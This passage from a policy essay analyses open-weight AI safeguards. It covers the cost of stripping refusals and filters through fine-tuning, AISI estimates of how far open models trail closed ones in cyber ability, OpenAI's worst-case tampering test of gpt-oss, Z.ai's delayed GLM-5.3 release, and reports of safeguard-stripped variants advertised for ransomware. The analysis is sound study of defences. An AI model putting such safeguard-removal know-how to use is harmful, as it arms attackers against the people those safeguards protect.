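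Black, an expert, had needed several weeks for the original experiment. The comparison is unfair to Black because Lukosiute could use code that other researchers had since published. Engineering experience also helped Lukosiute when the agent made mistakes, so Lukosiute's experiment doesn't show that a complete beginner could do the same.

The result was modest too. The retrained model became clearly better at predicting the viruses it had trained on. Its improvement on a small set of other viruses could have been due to chance, although the researchers stopped the training before performance had levelled off. They think the model poses little added danger because other public models already do better at such tasks.

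Even so, the experiment is fairly strong evidence that expertise won't be a lasting barrier. The work requires ordinary machine-learning engineering, which AI companies are working hard to automate. Closed developers could train their classifiers to recognise attempts to remove safeguards, which would help protect open models. But that protection would last only until open-weight agents could do the work, and open-weight models trail closed ones in general ability by only about four months, according to Epoch AI.

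### Whether larger models resist more

The essay says the whole approach depends on how tamper resistance changes with model size, and reports finding no published measurements of this. Several groups have since published measurements, all for small models.

The cost of fine-tuning per token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so *k* is 1 if attackers need the same amount of text whatever the model's size. It is above 1 only if larger models need more text to recover. The essay gives two reasons to expect larger models to need less text: they learn more from each example, and they may be able to reconstruct missing knowledge from related material, which Casper and colleagues list as an open problem.

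Glarou and Jaggi, who added active suppression to filtering, provide the most useful data. They measured how much medical text an attacker needed to match an unfiltered model at four model sizes, using the training settings that required the least text. The values of *k* below are calculated from their smallest and largest models, assuming cost is proportional to tokens multiplied by parameters.

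| Safeguard | Tokens to undo it at 113 million parameters | Tokens to undo it at 1.03 billion | Implied *k* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 130,000 | 100,000 | 0.9 |
| Filtering, then unlearning (RMU) | 170,000 | 150,000 | 0.9 |
| Token filtering | 160,000 | 230,000 | 1.2 |
| Filtering with suppression during pretraining | 390,000 | 2,090,000 | 1.8 |

The cost of undoing ordinary filtering grew slightly more slowly than model size, while the cost of undoing suppression grew much faster. With a *k* of about 1.8, a safeguard that costs $200 to remove from a model with 7 billion parameters would cost roughly $700,000 to remove from one with 700 billion, which is close to the stricter of the two requirements.

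That number is unreliable because it extends a trend from models of at most one billion parameters to one almost 700 times as large, and because the researchers changed the settings for token filtering and suppression at the largest size. In a longer attack, the suppressed models also lost their advantage over the token-filtered ones on medical questions.

The low starting cost is a further problem. Undoing suppression in the billion-parameter model took about two million tokens, which would cost between 5 and 20 cents if the price per token and parameter is the same as in the attack on O'Brien and colleagues' model. With the same *k*, the cost would reach only about $5,000 to $20,000 at 700 billion parameters, too little to meet even the easier requirement. O'Brien and colleagues' filter withstood far more training, but they removed a different subject and used a different test of recovery.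 A safeguard would need both the high starting cost of their filter and the favourable scaling of suppression, and nobody has tried combining the two.

In Rathi and Radford's experiments, larger models needed less retraining to remove the safeguard, measured as a share of pretraining compute, and this share fell faster for unlearning than for filtering. Pretraining compute grew with the square of model size, so a falling share means that *k* is below 2, but *k* could still be above 1.

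Maiwald and colleagues put the cost of removing a safeguard from a protein model at about $15 for 650 million parameters and $47 to $79 for 3 billion, which implies that cost rises with parameter count raised to a power *k* of roughly 0.7 to 1.1. There is even less reason to hope that larger size will protect refusals, since Hossain and colleagues found larger models no harder to tamper with than small ones.

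Together, the measurements put *k* near 1 for the filtering that developers use now. A $200 removal cost at 7 billion parameters would then become $2,000 at 70 billion and $20,000 at 700 billion. An attacker with $10,000 would be unable to afford removing the safeguard from the largest of these models for about two years if costs fell slowly, or about six months if they fell quickly. This is more protection than the $200 figure suggests, but less than the three years required in the essay.

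### How far open models trail in cyber ability

An open model's safeguards do not matter until the model can do something dangerous. If closed models reach a dangerous ability first, defenders have some warning before anyone can download a model that has it. AISI calls this warning period "preparation time" and published its first estimate of it for cybersecurity in July 2026.

AISI matched each open model with the earlier closed model whose results were closest, and counted the months between their release dates. It used 70 short tasks from its full set of 96 so that it could compare the results with those of older models. The tasks covered areas such as finding vulnerabilities, reverse engineering and cryptography. Eighteen were within reach of someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 suited people with one to three years in the field, 19 suited people with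 up to ten years, and eight needed an expert. Each model had five attempts at every task.

GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as two closed models from February, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was released five months earlier.

AISI also tested the models on simulated attacks on whole networks, which it calls cyber ranges. On the best known, a 32-step attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best closed models even when it came out. The headline range of four to seven months therefore describes GLM-5.2, but V4-Pro was further behind on long attacks.

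AISI gives the network results less weight because it had fewer ranges than tasks. The results also don't show whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or because it lost track of a long plan. AISI did little to get the best performance from the open models, so a determined attacker might get results slightly closer to the frontier than AISI did.

AISI had estimated from internal tests that the lag was six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, so defenders' warning time shrank by two or three months within a year. Open models were also cheaper to use. A long run on the network range cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro.

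Later estimates do not show the lag continuing to shrink. CAISI estimated a lag of about four months for GLM-5.3, released in August. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimated a longer lag for the same model, using an index that combines many cyber benchmarks. These estimates differ by two or three months, which is as large as the change AISI reported between 2025 and 2026, so the direction of the trend is uncertain.

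AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) concludes that the gap has broadly held. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November. On three new ranges with stronger security, it performed about as well as Mythos 5, which came out in June. The lag was therefore four months to the model's release and five to the release of its weights, and the five-month lag is the one that matters for tampering. Only three months before K3.1 Pro came out, UK AISI and CAISI had found Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K3, significantly behind the best closed models.

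Moonshot said it had cut hacking data before releasing the model's weights (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The model apparently still had enough hacking ability to match one that Anthropic had restricted to vetted organisations.

Even if open models continue to lag closed ones by the same amount of time, the danger can increase suddenly, because open models eventually make the same jumps in ability. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both models broke into a simulated network that had no deliberately planted way in, and they succeeded in every completed run. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test. If the lag stays between four and seven months, somebody will publish the weights of a model with this ability by mid-2027. AISI warned in July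 that it could not predict from its estimate whether open developers would reproduce the largest recent advances, but K3.1 Pro suggests that they can keep up.

### How much time defenders have

The lag and the removal cost can be added together. If *L* is the lag in years, the time between a closed model's release and the day an attacker with budget *B* can use the same ability without safeguards is

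T = L + max(0, ln(C ÷ B) ÷ ln(r))

*C* is the removal cost on the day the open model comes out. If the attacker can already afford it, the second term is zero and defenders have only the lag. The table uses a $10,000 budget and AISI's figure of four to seven months for the lag.

| Removal cost at release | Costs fall 1.4 times a year | Costs fall 4.2 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | 4–7 months | 4–7 months |
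| $20,000 | 29–32 months | 10–13 months |
| $740,000 | about 13 years | 40–43 months |

Raising the removal cost from $200 to $9,000 would deter poorer attackers but would not delay this one. Above $10,000, each doubling of the cost adds six months to two years of delay. The low end of that range is about as long as the entire capability lag.

These are best cases. Because models can be shared after their safeguards are removed, *B* should be the budget of the richest person or group willing to remove the safeguards and share the result, which could be far more than $10,000. The protection would also end as soon as an equally capable open model with weaker safeguards appeared.

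The warning also helps only defenders who can use the leading closed models or at least learn what those models can do. A security team with access to Mythos 5 had five months to find and fix flaws in its own software before K3.1 Pro's weights came out. A small company that relied on others for fixes had to receive and install them in the same five months.

In cybersecurity, the cost of removing safeguards currently adds almost no protection, because the leading open models have so few safeguards to remove. Defenders have only the time it takes open models to catch up with closed ones, which is now about five months.

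The effort needed to remove safeguards could delay misuse for longer in biology, where filtering is more practical. The delay would also need to be longer, since developing and distributing a vaccine usually takes more time than patching a program. But AISI measured only cyber ability and cautions against applying its lag estimate to anything else. Until someone makes a similar estimate for biology, nobody can say how much warning a closed model would give there.

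## How developers and governments decide on releasing weights

The capability lag gives defenders some months' warning of what open models will be able to do. Any further protection depends on what a developer does before publishing the weights, because the developer can do very little afterwards. So far, developers have made decisions about release almost entirely on their own. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel complain in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that developers have no shared standards. OpenAI and Z.ai have both delayed an open release for safety reasons, but they used the extra time very differently.

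### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Developers of open-weight models used to report mainly how often the released version refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues objected that a determined attacker will change the model first. Before OpenAI released the two gpt-oss models in August 2025, Wallace's team tried to make the larger one as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then tested it.

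They imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but unable to build a comparable model from scratch. Most published tampering tests use at most a few hundred dollars' worth of computing, so this one comes much closer to what a state could do.

The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusals fell to almost zero, and it kept its score on a hard science test. They then trained it further in each field. For biology, it practised using a web browser and worked through material that needed some expert help to assemble. For cybersecurity, it practised on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles that usually involve breaking into a program to find a hidden piece of text.

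Under OpenAI's policy, a model reaches the High danger level in biology if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. The researchers mainly compared gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below High. For the biology tests, they used a version of o3 that did not refuse, to represent what an attacker might get by jailbreaking the public one. They also compared gpt-oss with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

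In biology, the fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. On four more tests, which OpenAI ran with the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, the two models scored about the same on average. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally better than the other open models, but often only slightly. For example, it scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 on the SecureBio tests, and about the same as Kimi K2 on practical knowledge that is hard to find in print. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

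In cybersecurity, gpt-oss scored below o3 on every test, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. The extra training hardly helped, because there were no refusals to remove and most of the original model's failures came from general weaknesses as an agent, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve three quarters of the professional-level challenges. An attacker searching for flaws in published code could make that many attempts, but one attacking a live system would probably be noticed.

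OpenAI reasoned that if o3 was below High and the fine-tuned gpt-oss was no more capable overall, gpt-oss was below High too. Its internal Safety Advisory Group agreed. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, some other open model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss on most of the biology tests, so releasing gpt-oss would add little to what attackers could already download. Wallace and colleagues had not fine-tuned the other open models, so their comparison probably overstates how much gpt-oss added.

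This case for release doesn't depend on gpt-oss refusing anything, because OpenAI tested it on the assumption that attackers would remove its refusals. That assumption is right, given how easily refusals can be removed. Ordinary refusal training doesn't improve a developer's results on such a test, but data filtering or tamper resistance would if it kept the attacked model's scores low. If regulators or large customers demanded these tests, developers would have a reason to adopt methods that could narrow the gap between open and closed models in how hard their safeguards are to remove.

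However, the result depends on how skilled the tester is at training models. OpenAI used the same software it uses to train its reasoning models. A smaller company might miss an ability that a better-equipped attacker would later find. Even OpenAI's researchers used fairly simple tools and small training sets, and they did not try training the model on the biology documents that the company's filter had removed.

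The argument will also be harder to make for later models. In July 2025, OpenAI had already treated its closed ChatGPT Agent as High in biology, and Wallace and colleagues thought that even small open models might eventually reach that level. The developer of such a model could no longer argue that it was below High, only that someone else had already released a model just as dangerous. That reasoning allows risk to build up over successive releases.

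Özcan and colleagues call OpenAI's standard a moving target and object that nobody outside the company oversaw the decision. SecureBio helped with the tests and the evaluation group METR gave feedback, but neither could have stopped the release. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests.

### The two weeks before GLM-5.3's weights came out

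Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but withheld the weights. It explained that the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws had grown faster than expected, and that it wanted to finish its security assessments and strengthen the safeguards. Baptista and Chen, reporting for Reuters, quote Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly giving safety as the reason for delaying an open release. (Concordia AI wrote its framework for open-weight models jointly with Z.ai, so it isn't a detached observer.)

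At first, only selected partners had access, through Z.ai's own servers. The company opened its API to paying customers on 19 August, according to TMTPost's *GLM-5.3*. It published the weights on 28 August, two weeks after the launch, though *GLM-5.3* by noze, an Italian IT company, dates the release to 25 August.

*GLM-5.3*, from the Chinese business news service Yicai, describes tests that Z.ai had been running since GLM-5.2 with more than ten security teams, including groups from Tsinghua University, Tencent and the security company Qi An Xin. The teams searched real software and found 2,436 flaws in 269 projects, 1,097 of them of medium or high severity. They have been reporting the flaws to China's national vulnerability databases so that the flaws can be fixed.

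These results are good evidence that the models can help defenders, but they don't show whether GLM-5.3's safeguards work. *GLM-5.3*, published by KIberblick, a German site for IT professionals, concludes that outsiders cannot judge what Z.ai achieved in the two weeks. The model card, also titled *GLM-5.3*, gives detailed benchmark results but describes no safeguards.

The screening and monitoring that Z.ai announced at the launch do not come with the downloaded model. Z.ai had also reserved the most sensitive cyber functions for verified users through a "trusted access" programme. That restriction could have outlasted the release only if Z.ai had removed those abilities from the published version. Later outside tests found that GLM-5.3 had the strongest cyber abilities of any open-weight model up to then, so Z.ai apparently did not remove them, and the restriction lasted about two weeks.

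GLM-5.3's trained refusals come with the download, but Stokel-Walker reports that when Anthropic's researchers removed them, the model complied with every harmful request in one set of tests. Axios reports that Z.ai acknowledged it could not control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public.

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary guardrails with the lasting ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable models for security work. A temporary restriction can still help if defenders use the time to fix flaws, but two weeks is short for this. Security researchers commonly give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before disclosing it publicly, and users then have to install the fix.

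A delay is also more useful if bad results can change the decision. Z.ai announced an approximate release date before finishing its assessments, and kept to it. The assessments may have revealed no serious problems, or Z.ai may have fixed the ones they revealed. A developer could make a delay more convincing by publishing in advance which results would lead it to withhold the weights.

Delaying the weights probably cost Z.ai little, because for part of the two weeks it was selling access to a model that no other company could host, with subscriptions from $18 to $168 a month. This makes staged release easy for developers to adopt, and Moonshot also published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro a month after releasing the model. Because a delay probably costs little, it is weak evidence that a developer would give up much for safety.

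### A licence aimed at very large hosts

GLM-5.3's licence closely follows the MIT licence, a short and permissive text that software developers often use. It allows anyone to run, change, fine-tune, share and sell the model. Z.ai added one condition, which noze describes in detail. A company must pass a Z.ai security review before any commercial use if it meets both of these criteria:

- It sells other people access to the model, or to fine-tuning, in a way that gives them real control over the inputs, settings or training data.
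- It and its affiliates have had revenue of more than $10 billion in any twelve consecutive months.

Z.ai decides what the review covers and how to carry it out. The condition exempts companies that only build the model into a product feature or pass requests on to another host.

The review could let Z.ai influence how the largest cloud companies protect the model, for instance by requiring filters. But the licence sets no such requirement in advance, and those companies are probably among the hosts most able to run filters already. Smaller hosts and anyone running the model privately need no review. The review requirement also gives Z.ai power over its largest potential competitors in hosting, so safety may not be its only purpose.

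GLM-5.3-Flash, which has about 320 billion parameters compared with the larger model's 753 billion, has an MIT licence without the condition. By 2 September, people had downloaded it about 441,000 times, compared with 94,000 for the larger model. Criminals can ignore such a condition, though it can deter companies with legal departments.

### Weights for some people, or for some machines

A developer can also release a weaker version and keep the strongest one on its own servers, or delete a module containing dangerous knowledge before publication, as GRAM proposes. This helps only if the published version lacks the dangerous ability. Moonshot cut Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking data, but the model apparently kept much of its hacking ability. A reduced version therefore needs the same worst-case testing as any other release.

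Özcan and colleagues suggest that developers might one day give the weights of some advanced models only to verified users, for approved purposes. But a single recipient can leak the weights to everyone. Meta gave its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and somebody posted the weights online within about a week.

A developer could reduce this risk by encrypting the weights so that they run only on approved hardware. It would work roughly like this:

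1. The user downloads an encrypted file, which is useless by itself.
2. A secure part of the user's machine sends the developer a signed report of which chip and software it is running.
3. If the developer's server recognises both, it sends a key directly to the secure part.
4. The machine decrypts the weights inside protected memory, where even its owner is not supposed to be able to read them.
5. The approved software can include filters that the user cannot switch off, and the developer can stop issuing keys.

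Nvidia already sells data-centre chips with this kind of protection, mainly so that cloud customers can keep their data secret from the cloud company. Protecting weights from the machine's owner is harder, because the owner can open the case. In 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail. With physical access and equipment costing less than $1,000, they extracted secret keys from the protected areas of current Intel and AMD processors and also undermined Nvidia's protection. Anyone who extracted the decrypted weights could publish them, so the protection would have to withstand even the most skilled user.

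The table compares this arrangement with an ordinary open release and a hosted service.

| | Open weights | Encrypted weights on approved hardware | Hosted service |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's data can stay on the user's machine | Yes | Yes | No |
| The user can inspect and edit the weights | Yes | No | No |
| The user can fine-tune the model | Freely | Only as the developer allows | Only as the developer allows |
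| The developer can enforce filters | No | Yes, unless someone breaks the protection | Yes |
| The developer can withdraw the model | No | Yes, if machines have to renew their keys | Yes |

Such a model would have much stronger safeguards than an open-weight one, but because users could not change it, it would be a closed model that runs on the customer's premises. Counting it as convergence would be misleading. The model could be a good compromise for a hospital that needs to keep its records private, but not for researchers who need to see inside a model or developers adapting one to a minority language.

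### Why one developer's restraint may achieve little

Safeguards burden developers but mostly benefit people who might otherwise be attacked, and some safeguards are far more burdensome than others. TAR damages a model's writing more than any company would accept, while filtering hazardous biology out of the training data is cheap and seems to do little harm to other abilities. Open developers are therefore more likely to adopt biology filters than strong cyber safeguards, especially since they advertise their models' cyber skill. For example, Z.ai promoted GLM-5.3 partly through its high scores on finding and exploiting software flaws.

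The benefit of a safeguard also depends on what other developers do. Suppose that three equally capable open models each cost $300 to strip of their safeguards. If one developer raises the cost for its model to $50,000, attackers will use the other two models, and if a second developer does the same, they will use the third. Attackers face a higher cost only once all three developers have acted, so each of the first two can correctly argue that strengthening its own safeguards would make no difference until the rest act.

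This argument is weaker for the developer of the most capable open model. GLM-5.3 was the strongest open model in cybersecurity when Z.ai published it, and it probably remained so until the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in November. For those two or three months, attackers had no equally capable open alternative, so a safeguard that was hard to remove would have hindered them. Only a few companies reach this position, so persuading them to adopt such a safeguard would achieve much more than persuading many smaller developers. But the protection would last only until a rival released an equally capable model without the safeguard.

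Developers of open models have some shared interest in restraint. Özcan and colleagues argue that a single major misuse could turn the public against open weights, which would hurt every open developer, including careful ones. But a company that skips safeguards gains a commercial advantage while sharing the risk with all the others, so voluntary restraint tends to be fragile.

The US–China rivalry makes decisions about releasing weights harder. In *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Hall quotes the Berkeley computer scientist Ion Stoica, who doubts that restricting American developers would keep comparable abilities from malicious actors elsewhere. Stoica is probably right about abilities already available for download. His argument is less convincing for new ones, because the first developer to release them gives attackers access months earlier than they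 could otherwise have had it.

### What Hugging Face removes

Sites that distribute models can make it harder to find versions whose safeguards have been removed. Hugging Face's content policy bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. But a model without safeguards isn't necessarily designed for any of these purposes. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a widely used tool for removing refusals, told Stokel-Walker that the process simply turns a model into "an answering machine".

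In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose title advertised it for offensive cyber use. When Stokel-Walker's article appeared in Transformer in November, the same uploader still offered another version there with its safeguards removed. Users had to accept conditions before downloading it, and the uploader claimed that it refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. Another creator described a GLM-5.3 variant as built for offensive cybersecurity and claimed to have tested it on writing ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one such model and not others.

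The site seems to have removed the model because of its explicit label, although one removal isn't enough to show its policy. Uploaders can easily avoid a rule based on labels by choosing milder names. Testing what each model does would be more reliable, but it would take a lot of work on a site with thousands of models stripped of their safeguards, and a model meant for authorised security testing would produce much the same results as one meant for misuse.

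Taking down models whose safeguards have been removed would still hinder unskilled attackers, though not skilled ones. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove a model's safeguards themselves, but says this is different from offering the altered models to everyone. If Hugging Face took them all down, an unskilled user would have to find a copy elsewhere or learn to remove the safeguards.

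Companies that run open models for customers have more control because they can filter requests. They also handle much of the use of these models. Hall cites a Mozilla report that in August 2026, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, were Chinese and open-weight.

Large models are also difficult to run at home. GLM-5.3 takes up about 1,500 gigabytes in full and 217 in its most compressed form, which gives noticeably worse answers. KIberblick calculates that a desktop computer costing a little over €10,000 could just about load a moderately compressed version. These hardware requirements keep many casual users on hosted services, where the hosts could apply filters. But the smallest hosts have little reason to pay for filters, and a host without them may attract customers whom others turn away.

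### The EU's rules

Under Article 53 of the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, a developer who publishes a model's weights under a free and open-source licence is exempt from preparing the technical documentation that other developers must provide to regulators and to companies building on their models. The exemption does not apply to highly capable models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Article 55 requires the developers of these models to test them against attack, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep them secure, whether or not the weights are public.

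The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 do not count a licence as open source if it restricts use above a certain scale or requires separate permission for some commercial uses. GLM-5.3's licence would probably fail this test because of the $10 billion condition, while the MIT licence for GLM-5.3-Flash would pass.

The Act does not ban the open release of a model with systemic risk. Article 93 allows the Commission to request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and the developer can be fined for not complying. These measures work for a hosted model, but not for copies of an open model that people have already downloaded. The Act's preamble stresses that developers should notify the Commission early, because compliance may be harder to achieve after an open-source release.

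These rules mostly don't apply to people who strip safeguards from models. Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third as much computing as the original training. Removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. Other laws, such as those against computer crime, may still apply to what people do with the modified model.

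The EU's voluntary code of practice for developers, also from July 2025, lists initially withholding a model's weights as a possible safety measure. It also exempts signatories from their commitment to guard a model against theft if a more capable model is already available for download. The exemption makes sense because a thief would gain little, but it allows downward convergence, since each advance in open models reduces what signatories have to protect.

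### Chinese policy

China's main regulation on generative AI, the Interim Measures of 2023, covers services offered to the public in mainland China. Companies whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The measures set no conditions for publishing weights. Z.ai therefore has duties for its own chatbot that do not apply in the same way to a copy of GLM-5.3 on a computer in another country.

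Chinese policy also favours openness. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan, issued in August 2025, calls for a thriving open-source ecosystem, which gives Chinese developers a political reason to release weights as well as a commercial one. Z.ai's delay may be a sign that safety expectations are rising, but the company seems to have made that choice itself, and a competitor could choose differently.

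### The bills before Congress

The US government has also promoted open weights. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 says open models have geostrategic value. A year later, after the release of GLM-5.3, Axios reported that the administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate them. The government used export controls against Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, but these are poorly suited to regulating open models because US export rules generally do not cover software that anyone can freely obtain.

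Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals before Congress at the start of December, none of which had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in ways that matter for open weights:

- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. This is the most useful power for open weights, because the government can still prevent publication at that point.
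- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for harm that their models cause to third parties through unintended actions. Applied to an open model, such liability raises the question of whether the developer is responsible for a version that somebody else has altered.
- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, so it would depend more on the regulator using its power to block a model in time.

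Requiring a regulator's approval before release would put more pressure on open developers than on closed ones if the regulator assumed, as OpenAI did, that attackers will remove an open model's refusals. An open developer would have to show that its model was safe without refusals, while a closed developer could also rely on its filters and monitoring. American companies would then have a strong reason to filter their training data and make their models harder to tamper with, or to stop publishing their most capable weights.

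Such a law would be much harder to apply to Chinese companies, which publish most of the leading open models. Congress could instead regulate the American companies that distribute or host those models, which would keep the models off the most convenient sites. But people could still download the weights from a site in another country. A release standard would cover the most capable open models only if China adopted one too.

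## The arguments for and against expecting convergence

Laws and release policies would be less necessary if the gaps between open and closed models closed on their own. Writers on open weights give four main arguments for or against expecting this. Some of the arguments concern different gaps, so more than one can be right.

### Research is making safeguards harder to remove

The most hopeful argument runs as follows:

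1. Safeguards used to give way after a few steps of retraining, and the best now withstand about 10,000.
2. Researchers have published the methods, so every developer can use them.
3. As open models become more dangerous, their developers have more reason to use these methods.
4. Therefore, the safeguards of open models will become as strong as those of closed ones.

Stephen Casper, who studies AI safeguards at MIT, was hopeful about data filtering in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (2025) and expected progress soon on other methods too. But Casper also called the safety of open models an uphill battle and did not predict that they would catch up with closed ones. *Open-weight AI models are unmonitorable, unguardrailed, and getting very good*, an introduction for people who work in policy, makes the more modest point that as long as safeguards are trivial to remove, making them any harder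 to remove is worthwhile.

The rise from a few steps to 10,000 combines results for three different methods (refusal training, TAR and data filtering), so it isn't a steady trend. The last increase came from filtering one subject, biology, out of the training data of fairly small models. The number of steps is also a poor measure of difficulty, since 10,000 steps cost at most a few hundred dollars and computing keeps getting cheaper.

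Better methods may still appear. Casper and colleagues suggest making tamper-resistance training much longer, or doing it during pretraining, and using a wider range of attacks. They also suggest studying models that have never learned a subject, so that developers can try to reproduce that lack of knowledge in models that have learned it. But they say methods applied after pretraining may never be able to remove some kinds of knowledge.

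A published method can still be hard for some developers to use. Developers have to filter the data before pretraining, so a company with a finished model would have to start again. The details of the filtering also matter a great deal, as OpenAI found when its filter made no visible difference to gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues note that developers often don't report how much data they removed or how much computing the filtering took, which makes it hard for others to copy what worked.

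Rising danger gives developers less incentive to add safeguards than the third premise suggests, because misuse mostly harms other people and one developer's restraint achieves little if rivals don't follow. When Casper and colleagues published their review in March 2026, they knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it against malicious fine-tuning before release.

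Even if developers adopted better methods, open models would catch up only if their safeguards improved faster than those of closed models. Breaking the safeguards of the best closed services used to take an expert minutes and now takes days. According to *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, far more money and talent goes into making AI training cheaper than into protecting open models, and cheaper training also makes safeguards cheaper to remove. The essay gives no figures for this comparison, but it is very likely true.

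The evidence supports a narrower forecast. If developers of open models thoroughly filter biology from their training data, getting dangerous biological help from those models will be harder than it is today, but it could still be much easier than getting it from a well-protected closed service.

### Closed developers can use the same safeguards and add more

A second argument sets a limit on how well open models can ever do:

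1. Any safeguard that works in the weights of an open model would also work in the weights of a closed one.
2. The developer of a closed model can add filters, monitoring, account bans and withdrawal.
3. Adding these layers never makes a model less safe.
4. Therefore, an open model can at best be as well protected as the same model would be if it were closed.

AISI comes close to this view when it lists the measures that developers permanently lose by publishing a model's weights.

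A little arithmetic shows when an open model could tie. Let *H* be the number of harmful incidents that would follow if a developer released a model openly and attackers could tamper with it as they liked. Let *s* be the share of those incidents that the extra layers would prevent if the developer kept the same model closed. Then:

Residual-harm gap = H − H × (1 − s) = H × s

The gap is zero only if *H* or *s* is zero. The numbers in the table are invented.

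| | Incidents if open (*H*) | Share the extra layers prevent (*s*) | Incidents if closed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous model, strong service | 100 | 90% | 10 | 90 |
| Dangerous model, weak service | 100 | 10% | 90 | 10 |
| Model with most dangerous knowledge missing, strong service | 10 | 90% | 1 | 9 |
| Model with no dangerous ability | 0 | 90% | 0 | 0 |

If *s* is zero, open and closed release are equally safe because the closed service protects nobody. Equal safety is only desirable in the last row, where the extra layers have nothing left to prevent because the model can't do the dangerous thing. Filtering moves a model towards that row. In the third row, the gap has fallen from 90 incidents to 9, which is great progress if convergence is measured by the difference. But open release is still ten times as harmful as closed release, so there is no progress if convergence is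 measured by the ratio.

A closed developer could use any safeguard that works in open weights, but often has reasons not to. Anthropic plans to offer vetted biologists a version of Fable with its biology safeguards off, which would be pointless if the model knew no biology. Closed models therefore tend to keep dangerous knowledge and rely on filters to guard it. In the table, the dangerous model behind a strong service leads to 10 incidents, as does an open release of the model with most of the knowledge missing. A carefully filtered open model could therefore be at least as safe in one subject as a real closed competitor, though never safer than a closed copy of itself.

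Closed developers can add layers of safeguards, but some add weak ones, as FAR.AI's jailbreaks of Grok and Gemini showed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that attackers may be able to study an open model to find vulnerabilities that similar closed models share, without the closed developer seeing any of the attempts.

Extra layers can also do harm, as when they delayed Hugging Face's response to a break-in, so *s* should count the attacks that filters prevent minus those they make worse.

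A tie is very hard to achieve because the capability has to stay absent even after an attacker retrains the model or supplies the missing documents. No leading open-weight model has been shown to meet this condition in biology, and filtering is hardly practical in cybersecurity. Weak models meet it easily, since a model that can't help an attacker needs no safeguards, but fewer of the leading open models will be that weak as they improve. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda from an international group of scientists, treats safer open-weight models as a goal that countries share, but it accepts that some models might enable severe misuse if released openly, even with safeguards.

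### Attackers can switch to an open model

Özcan and colleagues describe a case from 2025. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4, a closed model, might carry a high risk of helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and protected it accordingly. By July, an updated version of DeepSeek's open-weight R1 was scoring higher than Opus 4 on combined measures of general ability. One company can therefore hold a model back for safety reasons while another publishes a similar one with few constraints. The argument from substitutes generalises this case:

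1. An attacker wants help and doesn't care which model provides it.
2. For every closed model, an equally capable open one appears sooner or later.
3. Attackers can remove the open model's safeguards and run it.
4. Therefore, the closed model's safeguards stop mattering, and protection converges downward.

Attackers care somewhat which model they use, because convenience matters. The group in Yemen that used Claude to design rocket software kept working around its safeguards, although open models were available. People often use the tool they know, so the provider of a closed model can still catch attackers who could have used an open one.

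A model with a similar average score may also be a poor substitute for a particular purpose. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmarks on which R1 did well don't match the undisclosed tests that Anthropic used to judge the danger of Opus 4. The case shows that a generally similar model was available, but not that it helped equally well with weapons.

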